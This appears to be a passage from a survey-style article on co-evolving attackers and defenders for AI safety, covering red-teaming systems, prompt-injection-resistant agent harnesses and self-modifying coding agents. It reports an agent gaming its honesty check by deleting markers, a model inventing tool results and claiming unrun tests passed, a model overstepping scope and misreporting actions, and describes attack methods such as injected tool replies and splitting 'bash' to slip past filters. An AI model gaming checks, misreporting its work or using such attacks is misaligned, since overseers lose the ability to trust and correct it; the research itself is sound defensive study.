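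The nine rounds of retraining are the closest of these defences to co-evolution with an archive. Each defender played new games only against the latest attacker, but its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. As a result, defenders given at least 16 visits usually beat the latest attacker and every earlier one. Retraining had therefore largely solved forgetting, and the defenders were not cycling as the rock-paper-scissors champions did.

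But the defended program again failed to recognise the danger when new attackers built rings of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against. The archive contained nine versions of the ring attack, and the program seems to have learned those nine instead of what they had in common.

The retraining made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended program, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% against the retrained one and had stopped improving. But the last attacker in the series, which had trained for longer, won 42% of its games even when the program used 16 times as much search. It had used 26% as much computation as the program. A low win rate for one new attacker is therefore weak evidence of robustness, unless we know how hard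 someone tried to train it.

A larger and more varied archive might help, but training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The attackers were also closely related, since each had started from the one before. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train many different attackers with less computation. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more retraining would make KataGo impractical to exploit, because attacking a retrained version already took more computation for each point of win rate.

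Both groups also mention leagues like AlphaStar's as a possible remedy, and there is some evidence that they help. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset and retrained their exploiters, and the main exploiters became less successful over time, so weaknesses in the main agents were probably getting harder to find. However, these exploiters trained against main agents that kept improving. The Go attackers had an easier task, because they could train for months of computing time against a program that never changed. Anyone who attacks an AI system after its release is in the same position.

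## Attacker and defender language models trained together

The Go attackers trained against a program that could not adapt. Several groups now train an attacking and a defending language model together, so that each keeps facing new versions of the other. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with two copies of a small model. The resulting defender did much better on most safety tests than one trained against a fixed attacker, but about half of the final attacker's attacks still worked on it.

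Researchers call this joint training co-evolution, although they do not breed or cull the models. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system in which at least two parts adapt and keep changing the pressure on each other. *AgentSafeEvo* uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of one attacker and one defender, with no population of either.

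### Archives of varied attacks

An earlier project, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), did use selection, but on the attacks. It used MAP-Elites, the grid method from the Core War experiment, to breed prompts that draw unsafe answers from a fixed model. The grid had ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other, with one prompt in each of its 100 cells.

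In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to target, choosing cells with weak prompts more often. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the target model answers it. A judge, also a language model, compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The new prompt replaces the current one if its answer is more unsafe.

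After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% against two other models. These prompts had survived selection, so a typical attack would do worse. Writing new prompts from scratch worked less well than modifying archived ones, probably because an attack for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every prompt above a quality threshold instead of only one per cell.

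The target model doesn't change during the search, but its developer can fine-tune it on the archive afterwards. Samvelyan and colleagues report that this fine-tuning made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to a second search, without making them less helpful. The developer then needs a new archive, because the attacks in the old one were found against the model before it was fine-tuned.

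### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed this delay in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles and learns from both at every step. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is a losing strategy.

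The researchers prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. Since the defender can always refuse, it must average at least zero against the attacker's prompts in equilibrium. If any prompt brought the defender below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to it, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

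However, "safely" here means only that the judge approves. The researchers also accept that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The rewards they used include extra terms that are not in the theorem.

In practice, the method helped but fell well short of the theorem. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training. Training the defender alone on fixed prompts lowered this to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%. Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

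### An attacker that builds whole tasks

A chat model can only give a bad answer, but an agent that uses tools can delete files or send private data to a stranger. It also reads more material that an attacker might control. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in such material to make the agent act against its user.

The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* writes a complete task. Given a setting, an aim and a list of tools, it writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the replies the tools will give. Any of these can contain the trap, which may be an injected instruction, a false claim or an exaggerated description of what a tool can do. The defender then works through the task over several turns, calling tools as it goes.

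Both models started as Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The attacker could not reliably write valid tasks at first, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on about 20,000 example tasks, half of them adversarial. They then trained both models for 120 steps, using 12,000 starting points, half of them harmless. For each starting point, the attacker wrote five tasks, and the defender attempted each one eight times.

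A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges every attempt. The defender gets +1 if it stayed safe throughout and −1 if not, and another +1 or −1 for whether it did the legitimate part of the job:

$$R_D=R_{\text{safety}}+R_{\text{utility}}$$

If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal counts as completing the task. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative average of the defender's eight rewards.

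Both models learn through GRPO, the method from the section on evolution strategies, which compares results within a group. For the defender, the group is its eight attempts at one task. If they all fail equally, there is nothing to compare and it learns nothing, although the attacker gets the highest possible reward. This is disengagement within a single task. To counter it, the researchers give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary:

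$$w_i=1+0.5\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k\lvert\sigma_k-\bar\sigma\rvert}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these deviations over the five tasks. The weight multiplies the task's contribution to both models' training. A made-up example shows the effect:

| Task | Defender's eight rewards | Attacker's reward | Standard deviation | Weight |
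| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | All 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | Four 2, four 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | Four 2, four −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| E | Four 2, four −2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The weighting halves the attacker's incentive to write more tasks like A. After GRPO's normalisation and the weighting, task A still influences the attacker's training more than three times as strongly as task D (0.83 against 0.23).

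### Results against a fixed attacker

For their main comparison, the researchers trained another defender against an attacker whose weights stayed fixed after its initial training. That attacker still wrote new tasks throughout, so both defenders faced new attacks. The table gives averages over three runs. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher in the last three.

| Test | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Attacker trained too |
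| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.11% | 31.01% | 17.84% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.37 | 30.00 | 6.53 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.20% | 6.71% | 6.18% |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success | 60.43% | 38.64% | 31.25% |
| AgentDojo, user's task done under attack | 53.64% | 61.43% | 66.52% |
| ALFWorld, household planning | 30.28% | 30.89% | 43.72% |
| ToolHop, questions needing several tools | 21.84% | 39.43% | 48.04% |

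The largest gain from training the two models together is on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with openly harmful tasks. The untrained model scored 50.37, the defender trained against a fixed attacker scored 30.00, and the defender trained together with the attacker scored 6.53.

The 30.00 figure also comes from training without the task weights, so two things changed at once. The researchers separated the two effects on Agent-SafetyBench, where updating the attacker lowered the success rate from 31.01% to 22.91% and adding the weights lowered it further to 17.84%. They give no such breakdown for AgentHarm, so we can't tell how much of the gain there came from co-evolution.

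On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to instructions injected into tool replies, the defender trained against a fixed attacker did almost as well as the one trained together with its attacker. The half-point difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

A model can get a low harm score by refusing everything, but this defender completed more legitimate work under attack and improved at planning and tool use. The researchers suggest that the attacker's difficult tasks were useful general practice. The three models scored about the same on a third test of general ability, which covers function calls.

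### Every attacker against every defender

To test whether either model improved against the other, which improvement on fixed benchmarks doesn't show, the researchers saved both models at several stages of training. Each saved attacker wrote tasks from the same 100 starting points, none used in training, and every saved defender attempted all the tasks.

The first attacker succeeded against the original defender 55.81% of the time, and the final attacker succeeded against it 92.59% of the time. The final attacker's success rate was only 49.82% against the final defender. Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker, so there was no sign of cycling.

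Between current opponents, the success rate only went from 55.81% to 49.82%, so the progress would have been easy to miss without the cross-test.

About half the attacks still worked on the finished defender. That rate may not hold for real attacks, because the attacker in this game writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool replies, while a real attacker may control only one web page or email. The attacker had also trained against this particular defender. On AgentDojo, whose attacks were not written for this defender, about 6% succeeded.

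A defender that fails against half of attacks is poor protection against anyone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Attempts on the same weakness are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Training also ended after a set number of steps rather than when the attacker stopped finding new attacks. More training might lower the success rate, or it might just strengthen both models again.

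The cross-test is also limited because all its attackers came from the same training run as the defenders, although its starting points were new. Researchers beat the retrained Go programs by freezing them and training new attackers against them, but nobody did this with the final defender here.

### Two populations instead of two models

*AgentSafeEvo* adds safety and usefulness into a single score. An agent that finishes the job but leaks a password gets 0, as does an agent that does nothing. Raj and Deb object to combining such goals this way because the choice of weights is subjective.

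One proposal is to breed a population of attacks and a population of guardrails, judging each on two criteria. Attacks should succeed and be hard to detect, while guardrails should block harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. Selection keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on both criteria and better on one, and a person chooses among those that remain. The populations take turns evolving, each for several generations while the other stays fixed.

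One variant in *AgentSafeEvo*, which applied the task weights only to the attacker, shows why this choice matters. Attack success on Agent-SafetyBench fell to 14.13%, lower than with the full method, but the defender scored 29.05% on household planning, compared with 43.72% under the full method. Under Raj and Deb's rule, both versions would survive.

The proposal also includes a measure of how much pressure each side is under. For a guardrail, this is the gap between its performance with ordinary users and its performance against evolved attackers. Raj and Deb take the method from wargame simulations and haven't yet tested it on language models. A match between language models takes much more computation than a step in a simulator, so they expect to need shortcuts, such as sampling the opponents. They also warn that breeding strong attacks is dangerous in itself, and recommend restricting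 access to the attackers and publishing only how well the defenders resist them. Wang and colleagues withheld the system that produced their adversarial training data for a similar reason.

### Satisfying the judge

In both Self-RedTeam and *AgentSafeEvo*, a language model judges whether the attacker or the defender won. A defender could therefore improve its score by learning which unsafe answers the judge misses, and an attacker could improve its score by getting the judge to label harmless behaviour as unsafe.

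*AgentSafeEvo* is exposed to the second risk because its judge reads the full record of each attempt, including text that the attacker wrote. It instructs the judge to treat this text as evidence and never as instructions. But it also instructs the defender to ignore harmful instructions from tools, and the defender needed a lot of training to do so more reliably. The attacker's reward also doesn't depend on whether a task is possible, so an impossible task rewards the attacker by lowering the defender's usefulness score, without exposing anything unsafe.

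The benchmark results are some reassurance, since they don't all depend on the training judge. AgentHarm, for example, uses grading rules written by people.

Liu and colleagues address this objection. They trained one defender with a different judge, and it beat the defender trained with the original judge on 8 of 11 scores, even though the original judge's model family did much of the scoring. Other judges scored the adaptive attacks and also found fewer successes. The defender also improved on tests that come with labels for which requests are harmful. These results are good evidence that the defender had not merely learned one judge's quirks, but weaker evidence against errors that several judges share, which are quite possible because all the judges are language models.

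People also sometimes disagree about what counts as unsafe. When Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 answers, two people agreed 83% of the time, and people agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time. So a model can judge ordinary cases about as well as a second person. But training searches for the cases where the judge is wrong, and average agreement is little evidence of how the judge performs on those.

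Even an accurate judge isn't enough if the score leaves out something important. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main model. A version trained without harmless requests caught more harmful ones than the full version, but it let through only 25% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 80% for the full version. Selecting only for the share of harmful requests caught would have kept the worse guardrail.

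### New attacks and larger models

*DARWIN* also provides the clearest evidence that co-evolution helps against held-out attacks. Its attacker is a pool of strategies for disguising requests, not a trained model. New strategies come from mutation, recombination and published ideas, and each joins the pool only if it succeeds often enough against a test model. The guardrail trains on attacks aimed at its current version, and its responses influence how the pool develops.

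The finished guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful requests across nine benchmarks. Guardrails trained with the same budget against fixed attackers or fixed data caught between 89.6% and 92.5%. Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of training. The success rate of these families fell from 54% to 26% as the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies. It ended at 49% when the pool stayed fixed at 50 strategies, and at 38% when the pool grew without feedback from the guardrail, so the feedback itself seems to matter. The researchers acknowledge that new attacks keep getting through and that the guardrail would need continual updates.

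Results elsewhere are mixed. Self-RedTeam was trained on single messages, and outside attacks spread over a whole conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model's size, compared with 76% to 88% for models without this training. *CoDeL* (2026), a co-evolved defender, did better against two sets of injection attacks that adapt to the defence. Attacks in the first set succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against the best competing defence, and those in the second succeeded 12.4% of the time.

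Training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks it hasn't seen. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning substantially weakened an agent against one held-out family of attacks, which then succeeded 91% of the time. The same attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against a version that also evolved the guidance around the model (the next section covers this approach).

It is also unclear how far the results for small models extend to larger ones. The only defender trained in *AgentSafeEvo* had 8 billion weights, and larger models were used only as targets. Joint training raised the attacker's success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% against a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. This shows that a small attacker can find weaknesses in large models, but not that a large defender would gain as much from joint training as the small one did.

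OpenAI tried something similar on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training an attacker with roughly as much computation as the company spends on reinforcement learning for its main models. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders at once, and it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Invalid attacks received no reward, which closes one of the loopholes in *AgentSafeEvo*.

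OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test it, Wallace and colleagues held back from training the stronger half of a set of attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-back group, and up to 89% in one. In a separate exercise, the attacker could query the model repeatedly, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI was testing its own product, but these results are the best evidence so far that this kind of training works on large models.

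The 4% figure needs some care, however, because GPT-5.6 had trained on this attacker's attacks, while the attacker had trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The defender therefore adapted last, whereas in Go the attackers did. Wallace and colleagues expect to train stronger attackers against their more robust models, which would be a harder test of GPT-5.6.

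## Evolving the software around a fixed language model

A company that builds an agent on somebody else's language model usually can't retrain it, so it can't train an attacker and a defender together. It can still change the *harness*, the software that gives the model its context and tools and checks its actions. A harness is text and code, so a language model can write mutations of it and a developer can select among the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses to resist prompt injection in *Evolution Under Fire*, and cut successful attacks on a small model from 282 to 17 out of 560. Other systems evolve their harnesses only to get better at their tasks. Some of these became less safe, and one tampered with a check on its own honesty.

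### Evolving for usefulness alone

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what happens to safety when nobody selects for it. One of their agents learned by taking notes. It worked through three rounds of programming problems, summarised strategies from its attempts, and read the summaries before later tasks. The model inside it, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never changed. Without notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs, and 0.6% of the requests succeeded. With its notes, it refused only 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. (The comparison agent had no notes at all, so part of the loss may come from having a long prompt full of coding advice, whatever the advice.)

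A second experiment is closer to breeding. A search program called AFlow started with a workflow that asked the model for a single answer. It revised the workflow over 20 rounds, scoring the revisions on ordinary programming problems. The best workflow asked for three answers and picked one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous.

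Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to select detailed answers. In one example, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. Having three attempts to choose from may explain much of the rest of the drop in refusals. If the model refuses a request 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). A final step that chose any answer over a refusal would therefore produce roughly the measured refusal rate. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough check.

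Notes can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for more than 50 conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by the 60th conversation its safety had dropped sharply.

Tools that agents write for themselves can also be risky in a new setting. For instance, a tool that safely unpacks a harmless archive may overwrite system files when it unpacks one prepared by an attacker. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of the test cases on average.

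Simple repairs recovered only part of the lost safety. Telling the note-taking agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step lowered the attack success rate from 83.1% to 77.5%. Measuring safety during selection is probably better than adding it afterwards.

### Adding safety to the score

An early attempt to do this changed only the prompt, the simplest part of a harness. Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Safest*, had a language model rewrite prompts to correct their mistakes on one goal until progress stopped, and then do the same for the other. The goals were performance on a task and safe answers to harmful questions. A further step combined pairs of prompts. The final score was a weighted sum:

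$$F(p)=w_1K(p)+w_2S(p)$$

Here $K$ is the prompt's task performance and $S$ is its safety. On a spelling task, a method that optimised only performance found a prompt that scored 0.72 on performance and 0.407 on safety. When Sinha and colleagues weighted the two equally, their top prompt scored 0.61 on performance and 0.933 on safety, and their fourth-best scored 0.69 and 0.80. The top prompt ranks higher because equal weights count a point of safety as much as a point of performance. A developer who disagrees with that trade-off needs different weights, and may not know which ones before seeing the results.

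A weighted sum also lets a gain on one goal make up for any loss on the other, as in *AgentSafeEvo*. Wang and colleagues don't use a weighted sum in *Evolution Under Fire*.

### A family tree of harnesses

Each harness in *Evolution Under Fire* is a folder of code and prompts that sits between the task model and its tools. It decides what the model reads, how often to consult it, and which proposed actions go ahead. Every step of the search adds one child to a family tree:

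1. A scheduler picks a parent from all the harnesses tested so far.
2. A GPT-5 agent called the Diagnoser reads the parent's code and test records, along with notes on earlier attempts, and reports what went wrong. It can't change anything.
3. A second GPT-5 agent, the Expander, edits a copy of the parent to make the child.
4. The child takes the tests, cheapest first, and joins the tree with its results.

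The main tests come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 user tasks in online shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attacked versions of these tasks, in which something the agent reads contains an injected instruction. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Some legitimate tasks depend on instructions in outside material, such as an email, so a harness that ignores all such instructions fails them. In another 28 tests, the user directly requests the things attackers want, to check that the harness can still do them.

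A child can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the initial harness's successes on each of these three measures of usefulness. The initial harness completed 27 of the 60 unattacked tasks with GPT-4o-mini, so every parent had to complete at least 22. Without this rule, a harness that blocked every action would be perfectly secure and could produce many useless descendants. Because the threshold is always based on the initial harness, usefulness also can't fall by another 20% in each generation.

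Harnesses that fail the rule stay in the records, where the Diagnoser and Expander can draw on them. A child inherits its code from one parent, but failures anywhere in the tree can therefore inform its design.

### Choosing parents from the Pareto front

To choose among the eligible harnesses, the scheduler looks for the *Pareto front*, the harnesses that no other harness beats, rather than adding their scores. It decides whether one harness beats another using the rule that Raj and Deb proposed for attacks and guardrails, applied here to more than two measures.

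The table illustrates this with two of the measures. It includes five hand-designed defences that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, outside the search. The first repeats the user's request after every tool reply. ROPE allows sensitive values in an action only if they come from a trusted source, ActGuard checks each action before it runs, AgentWatcher looks for injected text that influenced an action, and CaMeL stops outside data from controlling what the agent does. All figures are for GPT-4o-mini and are out of 560.

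| Harness | User tasks done under attack | Successful attacks | On the front | Meets the floor of 162 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial harness | 202 | 282 | No | Yes |
| Repeated request | 211 | 177 | No | Yes |
| ROPE | 166 | 24 | No | Yes |
| ActGuard | 138 | 10 | Yes | No |
| AgentWatcher | 53 | 0 | Yes | No |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Evolved harness | 219 | 17 | Yes | Yes |

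The front alone would keep AgentWatcher, which stops every attack but completes only 53 tasks. The floor removes it.

Adding measures makes it easier for a harness to stay on the Pareto front. If all four measures were used, the unprotected initial harness would rejoin the front, because it passed all 28 direct-request tests and the evolved harness passed 25. Harnesses must meet a minimum for usefulness but not for security, so one that nearly every attack defeats can still become a parent if it is the most useful.

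The test results are also partly luck. The scheduler allows for this by drawing a plausible true success rate for each measure, and it works out the front from these draws:

$$\tilde p\sim\operatorname{Beta}(s+1,\;n-s+1)$$

Here $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ tests. A harness with 25 successes in 60 tests will draw a higher rate than one with 28 about 29% of the time, so a small gap that may be due to chance rarely eliminates a lineage permanently. The scheduler then picks one harness from the front at random.

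Wang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones, allowing each 128 attempts at a new harness. The best eligible harness from Pareto selection let through 9.3% of attacks, compared with 19.1% when eligible parents were picked at random and 28.0% for a single line of descent, in which each harness follows from the last. The single line produced the most eligible harnesses (63, compared with 33 for Pareto selection), but its final harness let through 44.1% of attacks. The tree does better partly because it can return to an earlier harness after a bad run.

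### Feeding evolved injections back into selection

After the first stage of selection, the best harnesses resisted most of the benchmark's attacks, so those attacks could do little more to improve them. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved new attacks. The program started from cases in which a harness had finished the user's task and resisted the injection. One GPT-5 agent studied the case, and another rewrote the injected text, which was the only part they could change. Later attempts could build on failed ones.

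A new injection counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and still completed the user's task. This rules out text that merely confuses the agent and leaves attacks that a user might not notice. The search found 101 different injections that worked, and with 82 of them the agent also completed the user's task.

The next stage of harness evolution added these 82 attacks to its tests. An eligible parent now had to stay useful under them, and resistance to them became another measure for the Pareto front. The attacks stayed fixed during this stage, so there was only one round of feedback, unlike in the joint training of attackers and defenders, where both sides kept changing.

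To test whether the evolved injections helped, the researchers ran a second search from the same starting point without them. Each search made 128 more attempts, which produced 37 eligible harnesses with the injections and 38 without. Four harnesses from the search with injections let through at most 32 of the 560 benchmark attacks, compared with one from the search without them. Among harnesses at least as useful as the selected winner on all three measures, the best from the search with injections let through 17 attacks, while the best from the other search let through 146.

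The last comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The control had to match three scores of the winning harness, which came from the search with injections. The control did produce a harness that let through no more than 32 attacks, but it scored below the winner on at least one measure of usefulness. The equal budget also covers only the attempts at new harnesses, not the computation used to find the injections.

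In another test, the researchers replaced the evolved injections with the same number generated from fixed rules. That search also reached a 3.0% attack success rate, but its harness was less useful on all three measures. So simple extra attacks may provide much of the security benefit, while the evolved ones seem to matter more for preserving usefulness.

### What the evolved harness gained and lost

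The selected harness lowered successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 282 of 560 (50.4%) to 17 (3.0%). The researchers then used it unchanged with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 5, and user tasks completed under attack rose from 341 to 355. Without attacks, the larger model completed 39 of the 60 tasks with the harness, down from 41.

Results were weaker on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour besides obeying injections. A separate search on this benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B reduced the share of unsafe responses from 82.6% to 62.0%. Helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%, or about 48 fewer helpful responses to the 735 requests that an agent can safely fulfil. The search allowed this drop because the harness kept 88% of the original helpfulness, above the 80% floor.

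The hand-designed defence with the lowest rate of unsafe responses still had a rate of 70.5%, and its helpfulness was only 34.3%. Another, Progent, had 74.6% unsafe responses and kept helpfulness at 54.3%. Between Progent and the evolved harness, one is safer and the other is more helpful, so a developer would have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for the extra safety.

### Testing on the cases used for selection

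Wang and colleagues' headline figure is the winning harness's score on the same 560 AgentDyn attacks they used for selection. The scheduler chose parents by their results on them, and the Diagnoser read records of how the harnesses had handled them. The test with a second model also used these attacks, so it shows that the harness works with another model but not that it stops new attacks.

With 560 tests, random error on a 3% rate is about 0.7 points, so luck can't explain much of the fall from 50%. But GPT-5 may have written defences that are specific to these attacks. To limit this risk, the researchers checked harnesses for the benchmark's identifiers and for copied attack text. These checks would catch crude memorisation but not a rule that fits only these 560 cases.

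The evolved injections give some idea of how the harness copes with harder attacks. With the second model, the harness let through only 5 of the 560 benchmark attacks (0.9%) but 15 of the 82 evolved injections (18%), even though these injections had also been part of selection. ROPE let through 25 of the benchmark attacks but only 3 of the evolved injections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the harness, because the injections had evolved against harnesses from the same search and never against ROPE, but a real attacker would also aim at the defence in use.

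Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, did reserve half of the tasks for each kind of attack for the final test. Their system, HARD, learned from the other half. HARD has a single line of descent, with no competition between variants. A language model studies the failures of the current harness and repairs it, and the repaired version replaces the old one. The repairs consist of a written policy that the agent reads and rules, or gates, that block particular tool calls.

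The policy and gates together lowered successful attacks through poisoned memory from 63.9% to 13.9%, and direct attacks in the user's request from 66.3% to 12.1%. (These are from the paper's main table. Its text gives somewhat different figures, by up to about 7 points, but the improvement is large either way.)

The split also showed that one defence had mostly memorised its training cases. The version with gates alone built up 97 rules against attacks spread over several messages. Successful attacks fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the half it learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the other half. In one case, the attacker stored "ba" and "sh" in two variables and joined them to run the program bash. The combined version had 18 gate rules at that point, and none matched because the command never contained the word "bash". The written policy generalised better. When HARD evolved only the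 policy, 4.8% of the multi-message attacks succeeded on the unseen half, though this is just four of 83 tasks.

A split like this still tests new cases of familiar kinds of attack. Ruan and colleagues also let an attacker revise each request after watching how the defended agent responded. These attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against the combined version of HARD and 30.1% against the best hand-designed defence, a difference of about three tasks. With no defence, they succeeded 36.1% of the time. As with the retrained Go programs, the defence looked much weaker once the attacker could adapt to it.

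HARD also shows why a usefulness floor helps. When GPT-5.5 wrote the repairs for poisoned memory, the attack success rate fell to 20.3%, but the usefulness score under attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. Nothing in the loop rejected this harness. The 80% rule in *Evolution Under Fire*, which here requires a score of at least 46.2%, would have excluded it as a parent. Tests without attacks would not have revealed the problem, because the harness still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks.

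### An agent that rewrites itself

In both projects, one program works on the tasks and another improves it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two roles in a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a system that would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version uses benchmarks to test its changes.

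The first agent had a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, a parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of itself. This child is scored on the benchmark and, whatever its score, joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Its score and the number of children it already has affect how often it becomes a parent, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen. This helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their own parents.

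After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a version of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On a second benchmark not used in selection, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Among other changes, it now made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. This resembles the workflow that made AFlow's model refuse less often, but the scores here measured only coding. Zhang and colleagues reported no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents.

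They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text, without running the tool, when its prompt contained a very long history. In one case, it reported that six software tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them.

The researchers then tried to get the agent to evolve a way to stop inventing tool results. Its software added special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A model that invents a tool result tends to imitate earlier records, including their markers, so the check looked for markers in the model's ordinary text. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding invented results, and another point for using real tools in every call to the model.

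In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers instead of solving the problem. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the check found none, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents during self-modification. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code, but an agent could defeat the check without reading it. A parent-selection rule that simply favours higher scores would also have favoured agent 114 over agent 96.

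### Keeping the tests and records out of reach

The marker check was flawed because it relied on records from code the agent could edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in an isolated environment with time limits, and it could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents, but these protections didn't cover the markers.

*Evolution Under Fire* sets a different boundary by running each harness in a locked process without passwords or network access, where it can read only its own folder and Python's standard library. To use the model or a tool, the harness has to send a request to a separate controller, which makes and records the call. The controller also limits each task to 16 calls to the task model, so a harness can't raise its score with hidden extra computation. Neither the harness nor the GPT-5 agents that revise it can alter the tests, the scores or past results. The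 controller treats the test records as untrusted when it shows them to the Diagnoser, because they contain prompt injections that might work on the Diagnoser too.

A check for invented tool results would be much harder to defeat in this design. The controller could compare the calls reported in the model's output with its own log of actual calls, and the agent would have no markers to delete.

A locked evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. The digital organisms in Avida that recognised their test never altered it, and a harness could similarly learn to behave well only in situations that look like the benchmark. On Agent-SafetyBench, language models judge whether responses are safe and helpful, so selection could also favour harnesses that make responses look good to the judges. AgentDyn leaves little room for this because programs check what the agent's actions did.

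According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a self-improving system unmodifiable and letting it evaluate and stop the rest. Given what happened with agent 114, it seems clear that this part should include both the record of what the agent actually did and the test that reads it.

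## Keeping or discarding finished models by their safety tests

The simplest form of selection is to test a finished model and not release it if it fails. OpenAI did this in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but found in internal tests that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reported.

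### What OpenAI discarded and what it kept

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted by Rai, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). We can't judge how far short it fell without the scores and the pass mark, though her wording suggests a near miss.

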